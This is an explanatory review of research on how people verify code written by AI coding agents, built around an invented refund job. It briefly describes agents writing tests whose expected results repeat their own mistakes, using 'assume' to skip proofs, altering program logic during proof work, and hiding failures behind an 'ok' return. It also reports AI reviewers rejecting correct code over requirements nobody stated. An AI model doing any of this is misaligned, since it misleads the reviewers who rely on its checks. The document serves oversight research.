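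Judging whether a whole specification achieves its purpose is harder. In *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people judged whether specifications in a related logic would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture-the-flag on a grid. On average, they were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve valid and invalid specifications alike, much as Kaufman's participants did with postconditions.

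### Making specifications easier to judge

One remedy is to translate a formal specification back into prose and compare that with the original request. Clover, a 2024 system that Lahiri mentions, checks code, its description and its formal annotations against one another. Suppose an agent's specification for the refund job requires only that every refunded charge repeat an earlier order. An accurate translation would be "The job refunds only repeated charges, and may refund none of them." The owner would probably object that the job could leave every repeated charge unrefunded.

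This works only if the translation is faithful. A model that has seen the request may write "The job refunds all repeated charges" because the owner asked for that, hiding a gap between the request and the specification. It is safer to give the translator the specification without the request. A translation that leaves something out can also make a reader more confident and less accurate, as the results on under-specified comments suggest.

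A second approach is to make the formal language readable. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, built Astrogator for Ansible, a language for configuring computers remotely. Astrogator's specifications are restricted English sentences with an exact meaning, such as `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`. The word `remote` resolves an ambiguity, because a request to copy a file from one path to another could mean a copy within the remote machine or a transfer between it and the machine that controls it. All six models the researchers prompted generated a transfer to the remote machine, but the researchers had meant a copy within it.

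Astrogator also keeps technical details out of the specification. A user writes `install numpy`, and a hand-made knowledge base supplies the correct package name for each operating system. The user can judge what the program should install without knowing the package's name on each system.

Councilman and colleagues had the six models write 1,260 programs for 21 tasks and compared Astrogator's verdicts with the results of tests.

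| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 334 correct programs | 277 (83%) | 57 |
| 926 incorrect programs | 70 | 856 (92%) |

Because most of the programs were incorrect, one in five of those that Astrogator accepted was still wrong. Of these 70 incorrect programs, 61 would have met the specification under additional assumptions that did not hold on the test machines. For example, a program that fetches code with the tool git may assume that git is already installed. Astrogator can list such assumptions for the user to confirm, but the researchers did not use this step in the evaluation. They also wrote the specifications, so the evaluation tested how well the verifier works but not whether users can judge its language.

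With counterexamples, people don't have to search for the flaw in a general rule themselves. A tool can show the owner a specific outcome that the specification allows, such as Ana getting no refund, and ask whether the owner accepts it. *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (2026) describes one such tool, Foundry. A language model proposes scenarios and the user classifies them. A model then proposes the missing parts of the program, and a checker rejects any version that conflicts with the user's answers or with a general rule. The checker searches only examples up to a fixed size, so it can miss conflicts that appear only in larger ones.

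In think-aloud sessions run by Kaufman and colleagues, participants mostly tried a failing case when they already suspected a mistake, so a tool that supplies one could alert people who suspect nothing. The sessions did not test this, and the study of 15 programmers who used TiCoder remains the most direct evidence that people can judge such cases well.

Mutation checks find weak specifications automatically. Lahiri's method alters the output, while *MutDafny* (2025) makes a small change to a verified Dafny program, such as one a careless programmer might make, and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may be too weak to rule out the mistake. For example, an agent could delete the call to `refund` from the refund job. If the job still met its specification, the owner would know that the specification doesn't require the shop to refund anyone.

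Some surviving changes are harmless because they don't alter the program's behaviour or affect only things the owner doesn't care about. Someone still has to decide which changes matter, but "Would you mind if the program did this?" is easier to answer than "Is this specification complete?"

### What a proof takes on trust

A successful proof shows that a particular program meets a particular specification, given certain premises. A reviewer has to check that the proven program is the one that will be run. According to *DafnyPro* (2026), existing methods often have a model rewrite the whole program to add the statements the proof needs, and the model may change the program's logic in the process, for example by giving a variable a different starting value. The proof may then apply to the altered program rather than the original. DafnyPro prevents this by removing the added statements afterwards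 and comparing what remains with the original.

Viverra proves its facts about a reduced version of each program, in which no loop runs more than five times. Wu and colleagues warn that a fact can hold for the reduced version but fail for the original. Such a proof for the refund job would cover lists of at most five charges, and the invented list for December has six. Viverra labels each comment with this limit, but a reader has to know what the label means.

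A proof may depend on statements that nobody has proved. Dafny's `assume` statement tells the verifier to treat a condition as true without proving it. This has legitimate uses, but an agent that cannot finish a proof could also use it to skip the difficult part. A reviewer who doesn't follow the proof can still search for `assume` and ask for a justification for each use.

A verifier also needs a description of every outside component the program uses. For Astrogator, Councilman and colleagues wrote simplified descriptions of Ansible's modules by hand, and they note that an imprecise one can lead the verifier to accept a wrong program. A proof of the refund job would need a contract for `refund`. If that contract said a second call for the same charge has no effect, the verifier would rely on that claim without checking how the payment provider behaves. If the claim were wrong, the provider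 could pay Ana again on 31 December even though the owner had a valid proof that no customer gets the same refund twice.

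## When reviewers judge the evidence sufficient

No test, description or proof settles everything about a program, so at some point a reviewer has to stop checking and decide. Evidence is sufficient for approval when it makes the reviewer willing to accept the change. This definition concerns the reviewer's standard, not the quality of the change. Someone who tries only Ana's charges, sees one refund of 20 and approves the refund job has sufficient evidence by their own low standard.

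Finding out whether reviewers judged programs correctly usually takes an experiment in which the researchers know beforehand which programs are faulty. Surveys and repositories don't show this, because they record only what reviewers say they need and what they did before a change was merged.

### What reviewers look for in a colleague's code

Long before agents wrote code, reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes they reviewed, according to a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird that Wu and colleagues cite. Rahman and colleagues draw on two 2018 studies, one by Pascarella and colleagues and one by Spadini and colleagues, for the kinds of information that reviewers rely on. For the refund job, reviewers seeking this information would ask questions such as the following.

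| What reviewers want to know about | A question about the refund job |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Why does the job compare amounts? |
| Dependencies | Which payment library supplies `refund`? |
| Expected behaviour | What should a customer with two tickets get? |
| Surrounding context | Do the shop's staff also issue refunds by hand? |
| Tests | Who chose the expected results? |

Reviewers also take the author into account. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which acceptance of a pull request was associated with the contributor's history, their membership of the project, test results and the size of the change. A good record is weak evidence that any particular line is correct, but it is easy to check, and a colleague who has one can usually answer the questions in the table. When an agent wrote the code, reviewers need another source of assurance.

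### A survey of 239 practitioners

Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matched questions about pull requests written by people and those generated mainly by AI. Most knew both kinds well, and 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests.

Before looking closely at a change, 64.9% trusted AI-authored code less than human-authored code, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted AI-authored code more. When deciding how much to trust a person's change, 77.9% considered the author's track record. For an AI's change, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who prompted it, but only 32.3% considered the AI tool's reputation.

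The survey then asked respondents what most often convinces them that they have checked enough to approve a change, and what they do when part of it is probably fine but they can't verify that part in time.

| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough to approve** | | |
| My own reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
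| An explanation from the author or prompter | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| **When a doubt remains** | | |
| Block approval until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and document the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |

The differences for explanations and for asking another reviewer could be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. Half of the respondents named the same criterion for both kinds of change. Of the rest, 44 moved from tests to their own reasoning and six moved the other way.

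The refund job's two tests pass because the agent wrote the wrong expected results into them, so a reviewer who accepts passing tests as sufficient evidence would approve the job. A reviewer who insists on reasoning through the critical cases might reject it, but only if they think of a customer who buys two tickets at the same price.

Of the 225 people who answered an open question about what makes AI-authored changes harder to approve, 158 described approval as harder. Their reasons, as shares of those 158, were:

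- missing project context and domain constraints (40.5%)
- unclear intent, rationale and human understanding (29.7%)
- nobody accountable who can discuss the change (29.7%)
- code that looks plausible but is wrong (29.1%)
- needless complexity and duplication (27.2%)
- changes too large or numerous to review properly (26.6%)
- weak or misleading tests and explanations (15.8%)
- security and compliance (9.5%)

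The most common reason concerns knowledge of the project and its domain, which the code may not contain. One respondent wrote that with AI-generated code "there's no author intent to appeal to."

### Who can answer for the evidence

To verify complicated logic, 65.0% of respondents would run or inspect tests for an AI's change, compared with 52.1% for a person's. However, they accepted tests as grounds for approval less often when the change came from an AI.

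Rahman and colleagues explain this as a problem of "evidence ownership." Anyone can have a passing test as evidence, but someone must also be able to explain why it checks the right thing. In the refund job, one test passes only if Ben gets 20 back for his second ticket. If the owner asked why that refund is correct, nobody at the shop could explain it.

The person who prompted the agent is only a partial substitute for an author. Respondents looked to that person's expertise, but only 50.0% would ask them for clarification, compared with 70.9% who would ask a human author. When asked what they would most like to receive with a change, 33.9% chose a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" for AI-authored code, about twice the share for human-authored code. The share who wanted a named maintainer was about the same for both, though a name alone doesn't show that the maintainer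 understands the change.

The results fit the ownership explanation better than a general distrust of AI, because general distrust should make reviewers stricter about everything. Missing or weak tests would make 47.7% of respondents stop reviewing a person's change and 46.9% stop reviewing an AI's. Unclear ownership would make 14.6% stop reviewing a person's change and 29.3% stop reviewing an AI's. However, respondents chose these reasons from a list that the researchers had written.

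Despite the preference for reasoning, fewer respondents would simulate complicated logic in their heads for an AI's change (46.2%) than for a person's (56.4%), and more would rewrite part of it themselves (20.5% compared with 11.1%). Respondents may reason about which cases matter and then run them, but the survey results don't establish this.

The survey also can't show that AI authorship changes how reviewers behave. Each pair of questions appeared on one page with the human version first, which encourages people to contrast the two. Respondents may have pictured riskier or less familiar changes when they thought of AI, and they reported their habits from memory. Rahman and colleagues present the results as stated judgements, not observations of reviews.

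### What developers and researchers say they check

In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 users of coding agents, 63% said they review generated code by comparing it with the requirements, 56% by inspecting the diff and 53% by trying to understand the approach. Only 38% rely on automated tests and 21% on another developer. Tests also had a weaker role in the other survey. However, comparing code with the requirements is only as reliable as the requirements themselves. The refund function would probably pass a comparison with the owner's one sentence, because it checks the month and checks for repeated charges.

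In the survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't match the pace of generated code, and half agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Someone who sometimes does this could also truthfully be among the 43.9% in the other survey who would block an AI's change over an unresolved doubt, because that survey was about what people typically do.

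Wu and colleagues also asked about permissions. An agent may ask to run a command or contact an outside service while it works, and the effects may never appear in the diff. Among respondents who said they carefully check all or nearly all of an agent's code, 61% often allowed some kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, but the difference was not significant. Respondents most often did this for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%).

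For the refund job, such an approval could matter more than the code review. Suppose the agent asks to run its function once on December's charges to test it. If the owner clicks "allow," the function calls the payment provider and Ben gets his 20 before anyone has opened the diff.

People who program for research rely even more on running code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts collected from researchers in July and August 2025. In each account, a researcher described one task they had done with AI and how they had judged the result.

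| Check mentioned | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Used unit tests or another test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or other expert | 2.0% |

These figures are probably too low, because the researchers counted only what people explicitly wrote. Someone who described looking at a plot must have run the code, but the researchers didn't count that unless the person said so. They counted "I tested it" as running the code, not as using a test suite. Most respondents worked at US universities. Most also used ChatGPT, so the table covers conversations with a chatbot more than work with today's agents.

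Running code can be a good check when mistakes are visible in the result, such as negative ages on a plot. The refund job finishes without an error and displays no output, so the owner would learn almost nothing about Ben or Cy from a successful run.

Respondents' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably associated with the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task without it. A reviewer who says "I'm confident this is right" may therefore be expressing confidence in the tool, so asking what the reviewer did to check the program is more informative.

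### What happened when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and the average active developer opened 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

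The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

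Since the volume of pull requests tripled, the number with a written human comment appears to have risen by roughly two thirds, so people did not review less in total. But the number with no human review at all grew about ninefold.

Reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-authored changes in particular. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored were about as likely to get a human review as the same author's other pull requests that month, after adjusting for size. After the goal was set, they also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. Individual reviewers may well have been as careful as they claim, while the company examined a smaller share of its code. A survey about how people review a change can't detect that smaller share, because it leaves out the changes nobody reviews.

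The company's measures of quality changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undo earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but not against slower or less visible damage. A merge rate can stay high because the code is good or because reviewers have stopped objecting. Developers undo a change only if somebody notices a fault, and Ben is unlikely to complain about a refund he never asked for. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which placed no limits on its developers' use of AI.

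### Review in public projects

The evidence from public repositories is less consistent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that most pull requests by AI agents in a large collection received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place. When humans were involved, they often gave an agent further instructions instead of evaluating the change independently.

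When Agarwal and colleagues averaged across projects, however, they found little difference between agents and people, with 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's merged without human review. Averaging by project gives a tiny project as much weight as one with thousands of agents' changes, which may explain part of the disagreement. The date also matters, since Agarwal and colleagues found that the unreviewed share of agents' work fell sharply after mid-2025.

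Reviewers often leave little visible record of how they judged a change. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) manually examined 364 merged pull requests from agents. Of these, 79.1% had no visible exchange of feedback and no correction by a reviewer. Reviewers may have read these changes, found nothing wrong and left no comment, or discussed them elsewhere. The rate varied widely by agent. Only one of 167 merged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex had such an exchange or correction, compared with 29 of 49 from GitHub Copilot.

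When people do engage with agents' code, they seem to engage a little more than they do with human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than people's, although developers merged the work of all five agents faster. One explanation it suggests for the speed is that agents' changes may be smaller in scope.

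Merge rates can make reviewers look more cautious than they are. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared pull requests in five repositories, which merged 41% of agents' changes and 80% of people's. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' changes and 53% of the people's. Among approved changes, the merge rates were almost the same, at 95% for agents' and 96% for people's.

Much of the gap came from changes that nobody else had approved. Developers merged 61% of those written by people, usually their own, but only 12% of those written by agents. In the repository of Airbyte, a data integration tool, reviewers approved a larger share of agents' changes (72 of 169) than of people's (17 of 162). People's changes were still merged far more often, because their authors merged 136 of the 145 that lacked approval.

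### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experimental study by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

The study long predates coding agents, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in code review. But it suggests that in arrangements like the one at He and colleagues' company, the final approver may feel less responsible for a change that an AI reviewer has already passed. The doubled load could have a similar effect, since Wu and colleagues cite research in which people monitored automation less closely when they were busy with other tasks. Survey and repository data can't distinguish automation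 bias from a reasonable decision to spend less time on safe changes.

O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments on other AI aids in which making people work on a task before they saw the AI's answer reduced overreliance, though it took more effort. But explanations could increase reliance whether or not the AI was right. This supports the earlier advice to write down the expected results before looking at the agent's.

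Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly in companies that build advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could explain an important part, releases that depend on it would have to wait. For the refund job, an auditor might ask whoever approved it, "What happens to a customer who buys two tickets at the same price?"

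Such audits could work by sampling. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

A 99% chance of finding a failure requires 17 audits if *f* = 25% and 90 if *f* = 5%. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that auditors recognise them. Bodkin and colleagues have not tried the method, so we don't know whether it would make people's approvals more accurate.

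### Caution and accuracy

Reviewers' stated caution and their behaviour differ most clearly over authorship. Almost two thirds of Rahman and colleagues' respondents said they trust AI-authored changes less, but in the experiment with 385 developers described earlier, the author label had no statistically supported effect on whether developers accepted a revision. A label on one small change is a much weaker signal than reviewers get in a real project when they don't know the prompter or the agent. Even so, reviewers who distrust AI don't necessarily reject more of its mistakes.

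There is also little evidence that respondents' own reasoning, the standard most of them prefer for AI-authored code, is accurate. In the experiment with 86 programmers, participants recognised only about half of the incorrect postconditions and were as confident when wrong as when right. Reviewing a whole program is a different task, but reviewers who believe they have thought through every critical case could be mistaken there too.

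A reviewer's own reasoning is useful because it is independent of the agent's. The agent's tests are based on the agent's interpretation, but a reviewer who knows the shop may think of a case the agent missed. The reviewer can then run the program on that case instead of working out the result in their head.

Blocking a change over an unresolved doubt is a strict rule, but it works only if the reviewer has the doubt. A reviewer who never thinks of customers like Ben could follow the rule and still approve the refund job.

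## What a review record should contain

A reviewer who has never thought of customers like Ben could learn about them from the agent. A review record is a short, structured account that an agent hands over with its code. Each item answers a question that the code alone leaves open:

- Which reading of the request does the program implement? The record gives the interpretation and the nearest alternative the agent rejected, because it's hard to question a reading with nothing to compare it to.
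- What has to be true for the program to serve its purpose? The record lists the assumptions and marks each one checked, unchecked or uncheckable.
- What happens in unusual cases? The code determines the results, but readers may not know which cases to try. The record names some and gives their results.
- Why is each part of the program there? The record links each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test.
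- What did the agent leave undone?
- What is still in doubt?
- Who vouches for what? The record names the person, agent or test behind each claim.

Each of the three marks for assumptions needs a different response. A checked assumption needs a pointer to the evidence, such as a page of the payment provider's documentation. Somebody still needs to check an unchecked one. Nobody can settle an uncheckable one in advance. For example, the refund function refunds the later of two charges only if the provider lists them oldest first, and the shop can't know whether the provider will still do so next year. The shop could remove this assumption by having the function sort the list.

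The last item has to separate evidence from opinion. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) describes CrossAudit, a system in which AI models check the work of other models. CrossAudit labels a finding "verified" if ordinary code produced it and can reproduce it, and "raised" if it is only a model's interpretation. Each approval comes with a receipt that identifies the exact version of the work. A review record should also identify the version reviewed, because a later edit to the program can make any line of the record false.

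### The record for the refund job

Here is a possible record for the original function and the agent's two tests.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Interpretation | "Charged twice" means two charges with the same customer and amount, both in the current month. Nearest rejected reading: two charges for the same order. |
| Assumptions | Every charge has a customer, an amount and a time (checked in the database). Equal charges to one customer belong to one order (unchecked). A second refund call for the same charge does no harm (unchecked). The provider will keep listing charges oldest first (uncheckable). |
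| Edge cases | 20 on 5 December and 20 on 9 December: refunds 20. 35 at 23:59 on 30 November and 35 at 00:01 on 1 December: refunds nothing. |
| Links | "Charged twice": the line that sets `key`, and the test with two charges of 20. "This month": the line that compares months, and the test with two charges of 35. |
| Not done | No trial of a real refund. No handling of refunds that the provider rejects. |
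| Open questions | Should a double charge count if it spans two months? |
| Who vouches | The agent ran both tests with a stand-in for the provider. Nobody has confirmed the interpretation or the tests' expected results. |

The interpretation line would probably catch Ben's case. An owner who reads "two charges for the same order" is likely to recognise it as what she meant, even if she has never thought about customers who buy two tickets. The first edge case gives her another chance to notice.

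The second edge case would catch Cy's. The interpretation also includes the words "both in the current month," but she could easily miss them. A customer who paid 35 twice within two minutes and gets nothing back is harder to overlook.

This record benefits from hindsight, since an agent that never considered midnight on 30 November would have left Cy out. The record also doesn't mention that the function ignores the year, because an agent that had noticed this would have corrected it. An agent can record the choices it knows about, but reviewers still need tests to find the mistakes it didn't notice.

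### What developers say they want

*What Should I Do?* (Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2026) presents 35 guidelines based on what 860 Microsoft developers wrote in 2025 about where they did and did not want AI in their work. A year later, 258 other developers at Microsoft, GitHub and Pfizer rated the guidelines. Five of the guidelines apply directly to review records.

| What developers should require of AI | Applies to my work | I want to adopt it |
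|---|---|---|
| Back claims with evidence, and state assumptions, reasoning, scope and uncertainty | 99% | 99% |
| Ask for clarification instead of acting on missing or inferred context | 99% | 98% |
| Deliver output in self-contained pieces that a person can review | 98% | 92% |
| Do not make or finalise consequential design decisions, such as inferring unstated requirements | 92% | 84% |
| Do not certify the quality of its own output | 91% | 83% |

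These are the views of working developers. Seventeen outside experts had also reviewed the guidelines, but their feedback led only to small changes in wording and added examples. Only 8.3% of the invited Microsoft developers responded, and it is easy to agree that an AI system should state its assumptions. The ratings show that developers strongly want this information, but they do not show that it helps anyone find faults.

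An agent can't follow the fourth guideline literally. The refund function had to do something with Ben's two charges, so the agent had to infer a requirement or stop. Some developers described a workable version in which the agent presents its assumptions and rejected alternatives for confirmation before it proceeds. Developers would then see the first two lines of the record before any code exists.

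### Treating "unknown" as a warning

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) proposes 15 checks for code that hides failures. In one example, a function catches the error when saving data fails and returns "ok" anyway. The refund function doesn't do this, because it stops when the provider rejects a refund. But if the owner asked the agent to make the job continue after a rejection, a careless fix could hide the error, and she would think everyone had been paid.

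Reviewers mark each check as pass, fail or unknown. A scanner automates 13 of the checks, and people do the other two. According to Parris, "UNKNOWN does not mean safe," and where a wrong action would be serious, an unknown counts as a conditional failure until someone has checked. Under this rule, the owner couldn't run the refund job until she had found out what a second refund call does.

If the rule applied to every unchecked assumption, hardly any program would run. Parris limits it to critical parts of a system, which for the shop would include anything that pays out money.

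The scanner reported 0.435 serious findings per file in 955 files attributed to AI and 0.242 per file in 955 files by people. This supports the concern about concealed failures, but some of the patterns the scanner flags are deliberate, so not all the findings are defects. Parris did not test whether marking items as unknown changes what reviewers do.

### Showing the record at the right level

A record for a change to ten files could be long, so reviewers need a way to find the parts that matter. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) asked 17 practitioners what made such changes hard to review. Problems of trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous." One problem the researchers identified was that agents don't present their assumptions or the other solutions they could have chosen.

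Seven of the practitioners then helped to design a review tool with three levels:

1. An overview explains the whole change with diagrams and a guided tour.
2. A file view marks risky files and lines, and includes a second AI system's verdict as traffic lights.
3. A detailed view divides the change into chunks. A chunk is the smallest set of edits that a developer can apply without breaking the build or the tests. Each one links to the relevant parts of the prompt and the agent's reasoning.

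A review record would fit this structure well. The interpretation belongs in the overview, and an assumption about refunds belongs next to the chunk that calls `refund`.

The tool's measure of risk would be less useful for the refund job, because it treats a line as risky if developers have rarely changed it, and the refund function is too new to have a history. The expected cost of a wrong assumption is a better guide. The AI verdict can also be wrong, so Heander and colleagues want the tool to present it as a probability and leave the decision to the reviewer.

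In a survey of 43 practitioners who watched an animation of the design, 63% expected it to reduce their overall effort. Nobody had used the tool on real code, so these are only expectations, and about a third of the practitioners had taken part in the earlier workshops. The researchers left mismatches with the user's intent, the second most common complaint, for the agent to handle while generating the code. A review record would give reviewers a chance to catch any that remain.

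### Derived requirements in aviation

Engineers of safety-critical software have long had to account for behaviour that nobody asked for. Aircraft software must satisfy a standard called DO-178C. If the software's failure could cause a catastrophic accident, developers must trace system requirements through high-level and low-level software requirements to source code (*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, 2026).

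Every system requirement must trace to code and tests, and every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts against certification even if it works correctly.

Designers have to add details that the original requirements don't mention. DO-178C calls these details derived requirements when they don't trace directly to a higher-level requirement or specify behaviour beyond it. *Transition from Requirements Review Checklist* (2022) cites the rule that developers must define derived high-level requirements and provide them to the system safety assessment process.

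Suppose programmers decide that if an altitude sensor fails, the software should use the last good reading for two seconds. This may be harmless for the display they are working on, but a safety engineer may know that another system uses the same value to control the aircraft's descent. The programmers are allowed to add the behaviour, but other people need to know about it.

The standard also covers problems that developers notice before they write any code. QRA Corp's *Aerospace Requirements Guide and Checklist* quotes the standard's advice to examine requirements for ambiguities and undefined conditions, and to report inadequate requirements to their source for clarification.

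For the refund job, the owner takes the place of the safety engineer. Her request does not cover rejected refunds, so "stop at the first rejection" is a derived requirement, and the agent should report it to her.

The rule about equal amounts is harder to classify because it seems to trace to the words "charged twice." A reviewer who only checked that each line had a link would find nothing wrong. The link is useful only if someone also checks whether the code adds anything to the request. Matching on amount does, so that rule should also go to the owner. The record therefore needs an interpretation line in addition to the links.

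Aviation developers already keep such records for generated code. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes a project in which engineers generated code from a detailed model and then adjusted some of it by hand. They documented every manual change and linked it to a low-level requirement and the design. Their model already specified most of the program's behaviour. A coding agent that starts from a one-sentence request has to decide much more of that behaviour itself, so it has more to document.

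*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) shows that the amount of tracing depends on how serious a failure could be. The ticket shop could likewise keep a full record for the refund job and none for a script that renames photographs.

Advice specific to AI-generated code is narrower. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) argues that developers must check such code against coding standards such as MISRA C++, especially in safety-critical fields. Its examples of standards that apply in those fields are DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 62304 for medical devices. This is the researchers' view, not a regulator's ruling. A coding standard also governs how programmers write code, so the refund function could follow every rule in one and still pay Ben.

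### Recording the reasons

A link from the request to a line of code doesn't show why the agent chose that line over another. *Intent specifications* (Leveson, 2000) proposes a form of specification that includes such reasons, drawing on research into how people solve problems and work with machines. An intent specification has several levels, from the purpose of a system down to its implementation, and each level gives the reasons for the one below it. Engineers also record in it the assumptions behind their design and the results of their checks.

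*Reducing the Effects of Requirements Changes through System Design* (Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist) applies the approach to the control software of a NASA robot built to service the Space Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The aim was to limit the disruption when requirements change. Recorded reasons help because an engineer can see which decisions depended on the old requirement.

The interpretation line in the refund record could also include "Matches on amount because tickets sold at the door have no order number." The owner might answer that door sales are rare enough for the job to ignore, and then there would be no reason to match on amount.

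### The argument for disclosure

The case for requiring a record has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents settle questions that the request leaves open.
2. They can report how they settled them.
3. Reviewers can use the report to find choices they would reject.
4. The report costs less than the errors it prevents.
5. So agents should supply one.

The first premise is the easiest to defend because a program must do something with every input, even if it only stops with an error.

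Agents questioned through SatisFix disclosed requirements they had reinterpreted, and AssumptionMiner recovered about two thirds of the annotated assumptions in short programs. But both results also show that a report can leave out important choices.

The evidence for the third premise is mixed. Programmers who used Aporia's list of decisions had fewer false beliefs about their programs. But programmers often approved incorrect postconditions, which is another reason for a record to state consequences that a reviewer can judge directly. None of these experiments gave a complete record to reviewers of finished code, so this premise needs testing the most.

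The fourth depends on the program. Let *L* be the expected loss from a fault, *q* the probability that the record leads someone to correct it, and *r* the cost of producing, reading and checking the record. The record is worth having if

*qL* > *r*

In the invented figures for the refund job, the assumption about equal charges had an expected cost of 360 a month. If the record costs 10, mostly in the owner's time, its expected saving exceeds its cost in the first month if *q* is above 10/360, or about 3%. For a script with an expected loss of 5, the same record wouldn't be worth its cost even if it exposed every fault. The argument therefore supports records only for programs that can do real harm.

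### Incomplete, overlong and falsely reassuring records

An agent can't disclose assumptions it hasn't identified, so a second model can help by extracting assumptions from the finished code without seeing the agent's list. Reviewers should pay particular attention to any assumption that appears only on the second model's list.

A second model's list of assumptions helps more when the two models miss different things. If each misses a third of the assumptions, only a ninth will be missing from both lists when their omissions are unrelated, but the second list adds nothing when they miss the same ones. The real figure is probably in between, since models often misread a request in the same way.

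A record also gives busy reviewers more to read. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers said they find large or multi-file changes from agents difficult to review, and 51% said they have difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code. A good record could reduce the work of finding those problems, but a list of a hundred assumptions would add to it.

The usual suggestion is to rank the assumptions and show only the most important ones at first. One developer in the study by Choudhuri and colleagues wrote that clarification "should be risk-based," because too many questions interrupt work while unstated assumptions can be dangerous. The same applies to disclosing assumptions. The full list should remain available, because a model may underestimate a risk and put the most important assumption near the bottom.

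The most serious danger is that a tidy record makes reviewers more confident and less accurate, as incomplete comments seemed to do in the experiment with postconditions. One safeguard is to include a command that reproduces each edge case, so that a reviewer who runs it will see if the entry is false.

CrossAudit applies a similar rule to scientific reports. The model has to name the file and passage each number came from, and an ordinary program checks that the number matches the source. In Dong's tests, these checks flagged all 49 reports whose numbers disagreed with their sources, but none of the 25 reports whose errors also appeared in their results files and logs.

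The agent's two tests for the refund job have the same weakness, because their expected results repeat the code's mistakes. In Dong's experiment, an AI auditor flagged 23 of the 25 consistently wrong reports, so a second model can sometimes find errors that an automatic check cannot.

### How reliable are AI reviewers?

AI reviewers sometimes approve faulty code and sometimes reject correct code. Jin and Chen (2026) studied how often they reject correct code in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* They gave five models over 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program, and asked whether each program met its description. The models couldn't run the code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for a corrected program as well whenever the answer was no.

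The following table shows how many of the correct programs from the HumanEval benchmark each model rejected.

| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

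All five models rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than when they answered only yes or no. They also accepted fewer faulty ones, so the longer prompt made them stricter but no better at judging programs overall. Stronger current models may do better, especially if they can run the code.

Nearly half of the 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs were claims of a logic error, often without an input that would demonstrate it. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description. For example, an AI reviewer might reject the refund job because it doesn't email customers. That rejection would be wrong, but whether the job should email customers is a useful question for the owner.

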